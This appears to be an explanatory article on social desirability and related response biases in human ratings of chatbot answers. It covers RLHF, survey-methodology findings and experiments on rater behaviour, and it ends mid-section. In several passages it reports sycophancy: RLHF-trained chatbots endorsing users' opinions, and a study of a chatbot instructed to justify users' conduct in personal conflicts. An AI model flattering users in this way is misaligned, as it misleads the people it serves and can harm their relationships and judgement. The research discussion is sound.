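# Social desirability bias in human ratings of AI model outputs

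## How a chatbot answer gets rated, and how a report can differ from an opinion

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to answer questions in ways that make them look good, to others or to themselves. Survey researchers know it best from questions about drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour, where a truthful answer can be embarrassing. It may also affect people who rate the output of AI models. Companies that build chatbots ask many people which answers are good, and use the ratings to compare and train models. Both uses rest on the assumption that raters report what they think.

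A rater may be a paid contractor, a crowdworker who does small tasks online, a study participant or an ordinary user. The rater's private judgement of an answer can differ from the rating they enter, and a systematic difference between the two is called a response bias. One cause is the wish to look good. Raters may also want to please whoever asked, feel that a low score would be rude, or just want to finish the task. Most of what researchers know about these motives comes from surveys and experiments that did not involve chatbots, so it is often uncertain how far the findings apply to chatbot ratings.

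### The rating tasks and their two uses

The most common task is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Arena, a public benchmark that ranks models by visitors' votes, works this way. Other tasks use a numerical scale. A rater may score a single answer from 1 to 5, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a 5 as "correct, clear, and notably helpful". In some early work on language models, raters used an eight-point scale to show how strongly they preferred one answer to another, and researchers who study harm have used scales from 0 to 100. The easiest task is a single click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, or on an up or down arrow.

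Training usually relies on comparisons between answers. A developer who has only scores can create comparisons by pairing the top-scored answer with a random lower-scored one. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often record only which answer in each pair was chosen and which was rejected, so "slightly better" and "far better" count the same.

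Ordinary users supply the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the public votes. The preference data for training come from paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors inside managed operations, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. These workers generally get detailed instructions about which styles or values to favour. They are not a cross-section of chatbot users. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite OpenAI's report that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were between 25 and 34 years old.

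Comparing models takes little more than counting whose answers win. Training on ratings takes longer to explain. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it has three steps. First the developer collects ratings of a model's outputs. Then the developer fits a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers raters will prefer. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

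P(raters prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. In the last step, the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model replaces the raters in this step, so if it has learned one of their habits, the chatbot can learn to give answers that suit that habit.

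Besides human ratings, developers now train models on rewards that a program can check and on feedback from other models. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) address the objection that human ratings will therefore matter less. They don't rule this out, but argue that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

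Raters commonly judge three qualities: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A helpful answer serves the person who asked, but people disagree about what that means. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. To rate honesty, the rater must decide whether the answer's claims are true and whether it expresses doubt where it should, which requires knowing the facts or checking them. Even with unlimited time, people in a study cited by Casper and colleagues missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. To rate harmlessness, the rater predicts what somebody could do with the text and forms a moral opinion about whether it is cruel or unfair. This rating probably reveals the most about the rater's own values.

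### Labelling as a kind of survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that producing training data by hand closely resembles answering a survey. A labeller, their word for anyone who does this work, sees a prompt and a closed set of answers, much like a web survey respondent. The question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which response is most helpful?). Surveys and labelling projects both need answers that capture what people judge to be the case, from people who represent the relevant population. If the tasks are that similar, whatever distorts survey answers, such as unclear wording, question order or fatigue, should also distort labels.

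They concede that labelling differs from answering a survey. A survey respondent answers many different questions until the survey ends, while a labeller repeats one kind of task and often decides when to stop. Survey questions are mostly about the respondent, but a labeller judges something else. A survey is also used to estimate what share of a population holds a view, whereas a developer wants patterns from which a model can predict new labels. They consider RLHF feedback more like a survey response because it often asks for a personal opinion.

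Their clearest evidence is a 2023 experiment by Kern and colleagues, who randomly assigned labellers to different versions of a form for marking tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Labellers who saw the two labels on separate screens applied each one more often than those who saw them together, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better on several measures. Survey methodologists would have predicted a similar result, because respondents think harder about options when they must answer them one at a time than when they tick boxes in a list.

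The survey literature is less settled on the "don't know" option, and methodologists have argued for years over whether offering it encourages people to avoid thinking. In an experiment that offered it to half of the labellers, fewer than 3% chose it and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

This is good evidence that the form matters, but weaker evidence of social desirability bias in particular, because these experiments varied screens and options, and none tested whether labellers were hiding an opinion. Most of the hypotheses that Eckman and colleagues derive also concern wording, order and examples. Breaking the act of answering into steps helps show where candour matters.

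### Four steps from question to answer

In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) described four stages in answering an attitude question. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgement from them, and select a response. Eckman and colleagues apply the same stages to labelling.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot lists the combinations and names the gas each gives off. A rater has to score how harmful the answer is, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

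The rater must first decide whether "harmful" means that a malicious reader might misuse the list, that a careless one might get hurt, or that the text is offensive. The instructions may say which, but survey respondents tend to skip instructions, and raters may too.

Next the rater recalls relevant information, perhaps the warning on a bottle of bleach or a news story about a poisoning. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare this stage to drawing a sample that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily. If the previous item was a request for bomb-making instructions, the cleaning answer may seem mild by comparison.

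Then comes the weighing. This rater decides that the list will prevent more accidents than it enables, and arrives at a view: barely harmful.

In the last step, the rater picks the point on the scale that matches their opinion, here a 2. Tourangeau and Rasinski say that respondents also edit the answer at this stage, checking it for consistency with their earlier answers or for social desirability. The reported answer may be a compromise between the respondent's judgement and social pressure. The rater here thinks a 2 for a text about toxic gas could look careless to whoever reviews the ratings, and so enters a 4 despite privately judging it a 2.

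The sequence is only approximate. People go back and forth between steps, for instance when the options on the scale make them reread the question, and the process can be quick and more or less automatic. Tourangeau (2018) reviewed the approach thirty years later in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* and judged it still productive, but found that it had neglected motivational and social sources of error. Those are the sources that matter for candour, and they act at different steps.

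Social desirability bias arises mainly at the editing stage, when people adjust an answer they have already formed before reporting it. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) sorts the known biases by stage and places it there. Deliberate editing for an audience is called impression management. The review article *Sensitive questions in surveys* supports this account, finding that people often misreport on sensitive topics to avoid embarrassment and that misreporting depends largely on the situation. But part of the bias may arise earlier. In a lecture on such questions, Cantor (2012) listed selective storage and selective recall of information as explanations alongside motivated misreporting. A rater who sees themselves as cautious may recall more dangers than another rater would, and then honestly believe that the cleaning answer deserves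 a 4. A promise of anonymity is unlikely to change this flattering self-deception.

Demand characteristics are cues in a study from which participants can infer what the researcher expects or hopes to find. A change in answers caused by these cues is called a demand effect. A rater who is unsure may use the cues to form a judgement, and a rater who already has a view may report a different one to fit them.

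A sponsor effect is a change in answers caused by knowing who commissioned the study. It acts at the editing step if raters change their answers to please a company. Knowing the sponsor could also make raters more thorough. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) lists the wish to help a sponsor among people's motives for answering thoroughly.

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree or say yes regardless of what a statement says. Podsakoff and colleagues class it as editing, but Krosnick and Presser offer three explanations, and the step in answering at which it occurs depends on which is right. People who agree out of politeness or deference to someone of higher status may well be suppressing a view, while those who agree because it takes the least effort may have no view to suppress.

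That last behaviour is an example of satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out a considered one. In the weak form that Krosnick and Presser describe, respondents go through all four steps carelessly and take the first acceptable answer. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgement and pick something that looks reasonable. Satisficing is more likely when the task is difficult or the respondent has low ability or motivation. Raters also often earn a fixed sum per example, which Casper and colleagues note rewards cutting corners.

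People also change their answers to save themselves work. *Motivated misreporting*, a summary of studies, reports that respondents under-report in screening interviews and on questions that lead to follow-ups, because they learn that answering "yes" brings more questions. A rater who discovers that ticking "harmful" opens a second form has the same incentive to leave the box empty, even if they don't care about looking good.

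### Misreporting and sincere error

A candid rater can still give a misleading rating by misjudging the answer. A rater can also judge the answer well but misreport that judgement, and only this kind of error is response bias.

Chatbots trained by RLHF tend to endorse the opinions that users express, which is called sycophancy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. A rater who likes the flattering answer and marks it as better is accurately reporting their own opinion, though that opinion may be a poor guide to quality. The same is true of a rater who believes a false claim because of its confident tone, and of one who consistently reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

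We cannot tell from preference data alone which kind of error produced them. Some raters who chose the agreeable answer may have found it cloying but thought the company wanted agreeableness. Yet the two kinds of error need different remedies. Podsakoff and colleagues recommend anonymity and an assurance that there are no right or wrong answers, reasoning that people then have less cause to edit their answers. Neither would help a rater who overlooked a security flaw in code. That rater needs more time, expertise or better tools.

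### A simple model of a rating

The distinctions fit into one line:

rating = private judgement + response bias + random error.

Random error includes slips such as misreading a word or clicking the wrong button. These slips raise ratings about as often as they lower them, and one rater's slips are independent of another's. Response bias is systematic error that shifts raters' answers in the same direction.

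In the cleaning products example, suppose that raters privately give the answer a 2 on average, that the wish to look careful adds 1 on average, and that random error has a standard deviation of 1.5. The random part of an average over n raters then has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n, which is 0.5 with nine raters and 0.05 with 900. Hiring more raters therefore brings the average closer to 3, not to the private average of 2.

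Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about the strain of annotation work as a hypothesis, without data of their own, but the statistics apply generally. Effects that are independent across raters and centred on zero average out as the data grow, while a consistent bias in one direction remains, even if the raters never influence one another. Correlated errors also reduce the effective number of raters to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of raters and ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine independent ones.

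Some evidence suggests that errors in AI-related ratings lean one way. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. If the errors were scattered evenly around a shared opinion, the two averages would be similar. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. These results count against treating all error as noise, but they don't establish misreporting, because nobody knows what the annotators privately thought. The annotators were also scoring users' prompts, not chatbot answers.

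Averaging also leaves the private judgement in place, along with any mistakes that raters share. It recovers the mean opinion of the raters, which may differ from the public's. Some raters have no opinion on the matter, so the first term of the model is empty for them.

Pairwise comparison removes some social desirability bias. Only the difference between two answers counts, so a bias that raises both equally cancels out. For example, a rater who is polite to every chatbot will inflate scores on a 1-to-5 scale but still pick the same winner. Pairwise comparison doesn't remove the bias of raters who lean towards the more cautious answer because they want to look careful.

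Researchers can't observe private judgements directly, so they have to estimate response bias indirectly. They usually show everyone the same answers, randomly assign raters to conditions that should change only what they report, such as who will see the ratings, and compare the average ratings. Random assignment makes the groups' initial private judgements similar, so a gap between the averages shows the effect of the condition. It is harder to tell whether the condition changed what raters reported or what they privately thought. Someone who learns that a respected laboratory built the model may give an answer a higher score to be agreeable, or may read it more charitably and sincerely think it deserves the higher score.

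## Answering to look good: social desirability in judgements of harm, honesty and AI use

Research on social desirability began with personality tests. In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards asked some college students how desirable various traits were, and asked others which traits they had. The two sets of answers correlated very highly, according to Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias*, which means students tended to claim the traits that other students admired. They may have been flattering themselves, or people may admire traits that most of them really have, such as kindness. Psychologists argued about this for decades. When a rater gives a chatbot's answer a respectable-looking score, it is similarly unclear whether the rater believes it or wants to look good.

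### Scales that measure the tendency

Edwards then used items from a test of mental illness to build a questionnaire for identifying people who answer this way. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that this confused a wish to look good with good mental health. Someone with no symptoms will truthfully deny having them, but Edwards's scoring treated that denial as a sign of bias.

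Crowne and Marlowe looked for items describing everyday behaviour that people approve of but seldom manage, or disapprove of but often engage in. Staff and graduate students at Ohio State University judged 50 candidate items and largely agreed on 47. Crowne and Marlowe kept the 33 that separated high scorers from low scorers.

In the resulting questionnaire, Crowne and Marlowe's *Social Desirability Scale* (1960), respondents mark each item true or false. They earn a point for answering "true" to "I never make a long trip without checking the safety of my car" and for answering "false" to "I am sometimes irritated by people who ask favors of me". Totals range from 0 to 33. A single point proves little, since some drivers do check their cars, but a person who scores 30 is probably describing themselves too favorably.

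Later scales often correlated only weakly with one another, which suggested that they measured different things. In the 1980s the psychologist Delroy Paulhus proposed that socially desirable answers have two components, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement, in which people give flattering answers about themselves that they believe.

His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 20 statements for each component. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true), and only a 6 or 7 in the flattering direction earns a point. The self-deception items cover things like overconfidence in one's memory and an exaggerated sense of control.

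### Bias or character?

It is still unclear what a high score on a social desirability scale means. People who score high also tend to describe themselves as agreeable and conscientious, and report fewer symptoms of depression. They may be embellishing on every questionnaire, or they may really be pleasant, careful people, in which case the scales misclassify honest answers as bias.

Some evidence favours the second view. When researchers statistically removed social desirability scores from other psychological tests, some of those tests became much worse at predicting outcomes, whereas removing pure error should have made them better.

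In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983), a short retrospective, Crowne wrote that the scale appears to measure defensiveness and dependence on approval. He considered these parts of a personality, and argued that researchers who discard high scorers merely end up with an unrepresentative sample.

A rater's score on such a scale therefore can't show whether their harm ratings of chatbot answers are honest. A high scorer who marks many answers as harmful may be posing as responsible or may be unusually conscientious, so statistically correcting the ratings for these scores could remove good judgement along with bias. Researchers need another source for the true answer to tell the two apart.

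### Comparing answers with records

For some survey questions, such a source exists. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) collected studies that compared what people said with independent evidence of what they did, such as tax, court or voting records. They calculated two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of people who did something but deny it, and the false positive rate is the share of people who didn't do it but say they did. Careless mistakes should produce both kinds of error. A wish to look good should mostly produce denials of bad behaviour and false claims of good behaviour.

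Errors in self-reports tend to make people look good. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of the tax evaders denied evading tax. In some studies, self-reports understated tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating by more than 50%. For approved behaviour, such as voting or getting vaccinated, false claims were more common than false denials.

The bias is much smaller on some topics. Across five decades of Norwegian election surveys, 96% of answers about voting match the official turnout register. In a 2019 experiment described by Bursztyn and colleagues, Norwegians were randomly assigned to a telephone interview or a web form. On the telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web, while 0.3% in each group falsely denied voting. Speaking to an interviewer therefore added 1.4 percentage points, but most of the overclaiming happened even without an interviewer.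 Forgetfulness doesn't easily explain the rest, because it should have affected voters too.

Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, ran a similar comparison with recent university graduates, whose answers they could check against university records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a human telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. Graduates using the web form admitted more embarrassing facts and answered more accurately than those who spoke to an interviewer. Those using the automated telephone system fell in between.

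Chatbot ratings are mostly opinions, for which no such record exists, but the way a survey is conducted also affects the opinions people report. *Social Desirability Bias and Mode Effect*, an article from ICMA, an association of local government managers, describes a Pew Research Center comparison of telephone and web surveys. The share of people who said they were satisfied with their family life was 18 percentage points higher by telephone than on the web. Telephone respondents were also more likely to say that gay men and lesbians face a lot of discrimination.

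Raters usually enter their scores on a screen, so the web results are the better guide to chatbot rating. They suggest that bias will usually be smaller than in an interview, though not zero. A contractor whose supervisor reviews individual ratings may be more like a telephone respondent.

### When people edit their answers

*The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), an article about surveys of racial attitudes, proposes that the bias requires all three of the following conditions. Respondents must want approval, lack privacy, and have a clear idea of which answer others would approve of.

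Bursztyn and colleagues list motives instead. People may fear a material loss, such as a fine or the loss of future work, worry about what others will think of them, or dislike admitting something to themselves. The last motive can apply even when no one else sees the answer, so if this account is right, privacy will reduce the bias but not eliminate it. The Norwegian web results fit this view, although some respondents may not have believed that their answers were private.

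In the account that Bursztyn and colleagues give, respondents weigh the cost of violating a norm against the discomfort of misreporting. Suppose that both costs grow with the square of the distance. Let y* be the rater's private judgement, N the rating they think others expect, and w the weight they put on meeting that expectation relative to reporting their own view. The rating that minimises their total cost is

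y = (y* + wN) / (1 + w).

The rater in the earlier example privately thought the list of dangerous cleaning products deserved a 2 for harm but entered a 4. The formula gives this result if the rater thought a 6 was expected and cared equally about meeting the norm and being accurate (w = 1). It gives no bias if the rater doesn't care about the norm (w = 0) or if the norm matches the private judgement.

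The same formula shows that pairwise comparison can fail to protect against bias when a norm applies to only one of the options. Suppose a rater privately scores two jokes for quality from 1 to 7, giving a crude one 6 and a clean one 5. No norm applies to the clean joke, so its score stays at 5. If the rater thinks a decent person would give the crude joke a 2, and w = 0.5, the crude joke's reported score is (6 + 1) / 1.5, or about 4.7, so the rater picks the clean joke.

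### Which chatbot judgements carry a norm

How far these conditions hold depends on who is rating. A visitor who votes anonymously on a public site has almost no audience and nothing at stake. A contractor has a reviewer and may depend on getting the next assignment. Crowdworkers are in between. They usually work under an ID instead of a name, but Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could reveal personal information.

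The kind of judgement also matters. The table applies the survey findings to common rating tasks. Its predictions are extrapolations and assume that the rater has an audience.

| What the rater judges | Likely norm | Predicted effect on the reported rating |
|---|---|---|
| An offensive joke | Decent people don't enjoy it | Too low for quality, too high for harm |
| Sexual content | Respectable people disapprove | Too low for helpfulness, too high for harm |
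| A political answer | Depends on the rater's social circle | Shifts towards the circle's view, or towards a neutral answer |
| A refusal of a risky request | Responsible people favour caution | Too high |
| Flattery of the user | Sensible people see through it | Too low |
| The truth of a factual claim | Competent people can tell | More certain than the rater really is |
| Whether code runs | No moral norm | Little or no effect |

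The predictions for jokes and sexual content have the strongest support, because people under-report disapproved behaviour in surveys. But what counts as disapproved depends on the audience, so raters on a project that asks for edgy comedy may exaggerate how much they enjoy it.

The bias is harder to predict for political answers because raters belong to different groups. If half of them feel pressure to favour one side and half the other, the biases may cancel in the average. They won't cancel if most raters share a background, or if all of them believe the company wants neutrality.

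Raters can face competing norms when they judge a refusal. If a chatbot declines to help with a weapon, they can approve without risk of looking bad. If it declines to explain a common medicine, they may want to look responsible but not prudish or patronising. Social desirability bias should favour refusals most when the request sounds alarming and its real danger is hard to judge.

Raters judging factual claims may guess rather than admit ignorance, because they want to appear competent. For example, a rater who can't tell whether a statement about tax law is true may choose "accurate" or "inaccurate" instead of "unsure".

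The wish to look competent could also affect ratings of code, even though the rater can run the program and no answer is morally better than another. Two experiments on image labelling show that it can affect tasks without moral content.

### Being watched while using AI

In Almog (2025), *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 220 Americans from the research platform Prolific sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as cat, truck and oven. After each choice, they saw an AI model's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the model was right 85% of the time. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

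All participants had to join a short video call to find out whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average participant's rate. The bonus rules were the same for everyone, so participants had no financial reason to ignore good advice.

Participants who expected a review switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the other group, which switched in 44% of rounds. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, against 80.9% in the other group. Almog roughly calculates that the AI recommendations they rejected as a result were right 85% of the time, while the answers they kept were right about 25% of the time. Their initial choices were no more accurate and did not take significantly longer, so extra effort doesn't explain the difference. More of them said they felt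 uncomfortable about the call (42 against 27), and fewer strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 against 55).

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, repeated the task with 450 freelancers hired on Upwork, an online job market, who had experience in data annotation or related work. A human resources specialist would score each worker, and those scores affected who got a second job at double the pay. In one condition the specialist saw only the worker's accuracy, while in two others the specialist also saw how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI.

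When their use of AI was visible, workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was not, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though workers knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. Telling workers that the specialist had been informed of their strong track records made no difference.

Almog explains the behaviour with a rule. Let p be a worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the AI's accuracy. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. A worker who expects the evaluator to penalise reliance on AI, with a penalty equivalent to λ in accuracy, will switch only when p is below κ − λ. With κ = 0.85 and λ = 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure will keep their own answer, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

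The workers' fear was partly justified. When some of them later evaluated other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one mistake, although their own pay depended only on accuracy. Workers could also choose what their public feedback should emphasise. Those whose AI use would also appear in that feedback were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement, which suggests they wanted to look competent.

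These experiments measured whether people followed AI advice, and nobody rated a chatbot's answer. They are still relevant to rating because the workers were producing the kind of labels developers use to train models, and having an audience made those labels worse. A rater who uses an AI tool to check code or facts might likewise ignore a correct warning in order to look independent. These results don't show whether a visible reviewer also changes ratings of harm or helpfulness.

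### Admitting to the use of AI

People also seem reluctant to say that they use AI. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Since the students and their peers belong to the same population, the two figures should be close if everyone answers truthfully and knows what others do.

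To find out why they differed, the researchers showed the result to other undergraduates and asked for explanations. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports that these students mostly pointed to shame and worries about seeming incompetent. That makes social desirability bias plausible, but the students were explaining other people's answers. Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, for example because a few enthusiastic users are easy to notice.

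In *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, Imas acknowledged that the team had no record of actual use, but he thought the true figure was much closer to 90%. He expected the bias to reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, where employees might exaggerate their use.

The 60% figure may already be out of date. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) found in a spring 2026 survey at one university that 84% of students reported using generative AI at least once a week. Use may have grown, or students may have become less embarrassed about it, and self-reports can't separate the two.

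Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform where people complete online surveys and rating tasks. They asked some of the workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The others took part in a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements in a list are true of them. The researchers compared average counts with and without the statement about AI to estimate how common AI use was without learning any individual's answer. Their estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct figure.

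This seems to be evidence against strong social desirability bias. But the researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68.4% had used it to help with a study at least once.

The two groups are not directly comparable, but about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the workers who shared their histories, about 43% of all surveyed workers would have used it on a study (0.63 × 0.684), even if none of the less frequent users had. That is about three times the list experiment's estimate.

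The difference may have causes other than concealment. The workers who shared their histories were experienced, and their records spanned more than three years. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of their submissions, so many workers could have forgotten an isolated case. Some may not have counted a quick question as help. A list experiment also hides answers only from the researchers, so it doesn't make people more willing to admit something to themselves.

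Other evidence suggests that people conceal AI use where the rules are stricter. In a list experiment about cheating with chatbots, researchers estimated that almost three times as many students had cheated as admitted it when asked directly. Admitting to cheating is riskier than admitting to AI use on a survey site, so the three conditions would predict a larger gap.

Among the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, 55% included AI-supplied content for subjective or personal responses, such as attitudes and evaluations. When raters have a chatbot make a judgement and don't disclose it, the rating may not reflect what they privately think. At 1% of submissions, this is a small problem on Prolific, but it could be larger on projects with longer or duller tasks.

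### What people say about flattery and what they choose

If sensible people are expected to see through flattery, raters who feel watched should understate how much they like it. Preference data still favour answers that agree with the user, so either this understatement is too weak to cancel the appeal of agreement or too few raters feel watched.

A direct test would compare what people say about a flattering chatbot with what they choose in private. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come close to part of this test in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Participants saw no label, only a notice that the chatbot was an AI, or a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. One version of the warning added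 that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

The notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery lowered some ratings slightly. Compared with participants who saw no label, those who saw the shorter warning rated their moral trust in the chatbot 0.18 standard deviations lower and their likelihood of returning to it 0.15 lower. Only the longer warning reduced the rated quality of the responses, by 0.14. Neither warning reliably changed how far participants thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Participants who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot.

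Social desirability could explain part of this. Once a banner says that the chatbot flatters people, praising it highly may look gullible, so participants may have lowered their scores while privately liking it as much as before. They may also have sincerely trusted it less and still found its advice persuasive. Or they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which would be a demand effect. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations. It also recorded only what participants said they would do, not whether they used the chatbot again or apologised.

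None of these studies isolates social desirability in ratings of flattering answers, and none tests it for cautious answers or refusals. Researchers could test for it by giving all raters the same answers and telling a random half that a named reviewer will see their scores. Afterwards, all raters would privately choose which chatbot to keep using. If the reviewed raters scored flattering answers lower than the others did but chose the flattering chatbot just as often, they were probably changing their scores to look good.

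## Raters who know who made the system

Raters who hide a low opinion of a refusal are protecting their own image. Raters may also change their answers to please whoever built the system, especially if that person is the one asking. Even raters who don't want to please anyone may expect more from an answer if it comes from a famous company, or less if it comes from a machine. The clearest measurement of how a maker's presence can affect ratings comes from a study of video players on phones, not chatbots.

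### Two phones in Bangalore

For *Yours is Better!* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues conducted 450 two- to three-minute interviews in Bangalore, India, in July and August 2011. The interviewer carried two identical smartphones with the same 21-second clip of a popular local music video, played in the same player at the same volume and brightness.

She introduced herself as a computer science researcher trying to improve video players on mobile phones. She said the same video would play on both phones, "but this phone uses my new player", and pointed to one of them. She asked for an honest opinion and played each clip once, in random order. Then she asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same, and why.

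Two female graduate students did the interviews. One was a white English speaker who had been in Bangalore for about a month. The other was an Indian who had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke Kannada, the local language. They interviewed 200 students at the Indian Institute of Science, an elite graduate institute, and 250 drivers of auto rickshaws, which are three-wheeled taxis. The students were roughly the interviewers' social equals. The drivers usually had some high-school education and earned between $5 and $10 a day. Most spoke little English, so the local interviewer translated for the foreign one, and these drivers answered in front of both women.

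In the first experiment the clips were identical, so the only correct answer was "the same". In the table, each row below the total represents 50 people.

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's phone | Preferred the other phone | Saw no difference | Ratio of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 103 | 41 | 56 | 2.5 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
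| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |

If the interviewer's claim had made no difference, the preferences would have split about evenly. A split of 103 to 41 is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

The effect of the foreign interviewer is less certain. Among drivers, her ratio of 5 to 1 was not significantly different from the local interviewer's 2.1 to 1 (p = 0.13). The difference between drivers and students who met her was not significant either (p = 0.15). These tests exclude everyone who saw no difference, which leaves only 28 of the drivers who met the local interviewer.

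The omitted answers, however, differed between the two interviewers. With the local interviewer, 44% of drivers correctly said that the clips looked the same, but only 16% did with the foreign interviewer. By a standard test, chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The original analysis did not include this comparison, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that the foreign interviewer's presence changed the drivers' answers even in the first experiment.

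### A clip that was plainly worse

In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues degraded one of the two clips. They cut its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 pixels, halved its frame rate, and showed it stretched across the full screen. The interviewer told one group that the degraded clip was running on her new player, and told the other group nothing about whose player was whose. Each group again had 50 people.

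| Participants | Whose player showed the degraded clip | Preferred the degraded clip | Preferred the good clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody's in particular | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | The local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | The foreign interviewer's, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody's in particular | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | The foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

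The researchers did not pair students with a local interviewer, because the choice of interviewer had made no significant difference to students in the first experiment.

When the interviewer claimed neither clip, 8% of drivers chose the worse one. That rose to 36% when the local interviewer claimed the worse clip and 54% when the foreign interviewer did. Among students, it rose from 2% to 20%. All three increases were statistically significant. The difference between the two interviewers was only just significant (p = 0.049).

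A split of 27 to 19 is compatible with no real preference, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes participants as preferring the inferior clip. The result is still striking because 76% of drivers picked out the better clip when nobody laid claim to the other, and a researcher who relied on the foreign interviewer's data would have missed a difference that large.

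Dell and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. All the participants were men, and both interviewers were women. The researchers recruited the drivers on a single street, in a country where Western visitors often get special treatment, and they note that people elsewhere may be suspicious of outsiders. The foreign interviewer always had a translator when she spoke to drivers, so either her status or the presence of a second person could explain the larger effect.

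The script called the player "new" as well as "my", and people may favour a new device whoever made it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of two touch devices in which perceived novelty largely explained how attractive and pleasant people found them. Novelty could account for part of the preference in Bangalore, but not for the difference between the two interviewers, because both used the same words.

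### Courtesy, status, helpfulness or trust

The drivers and students may have had several reasons for choosing the interviewer's phone, and some of these would not be response bias.

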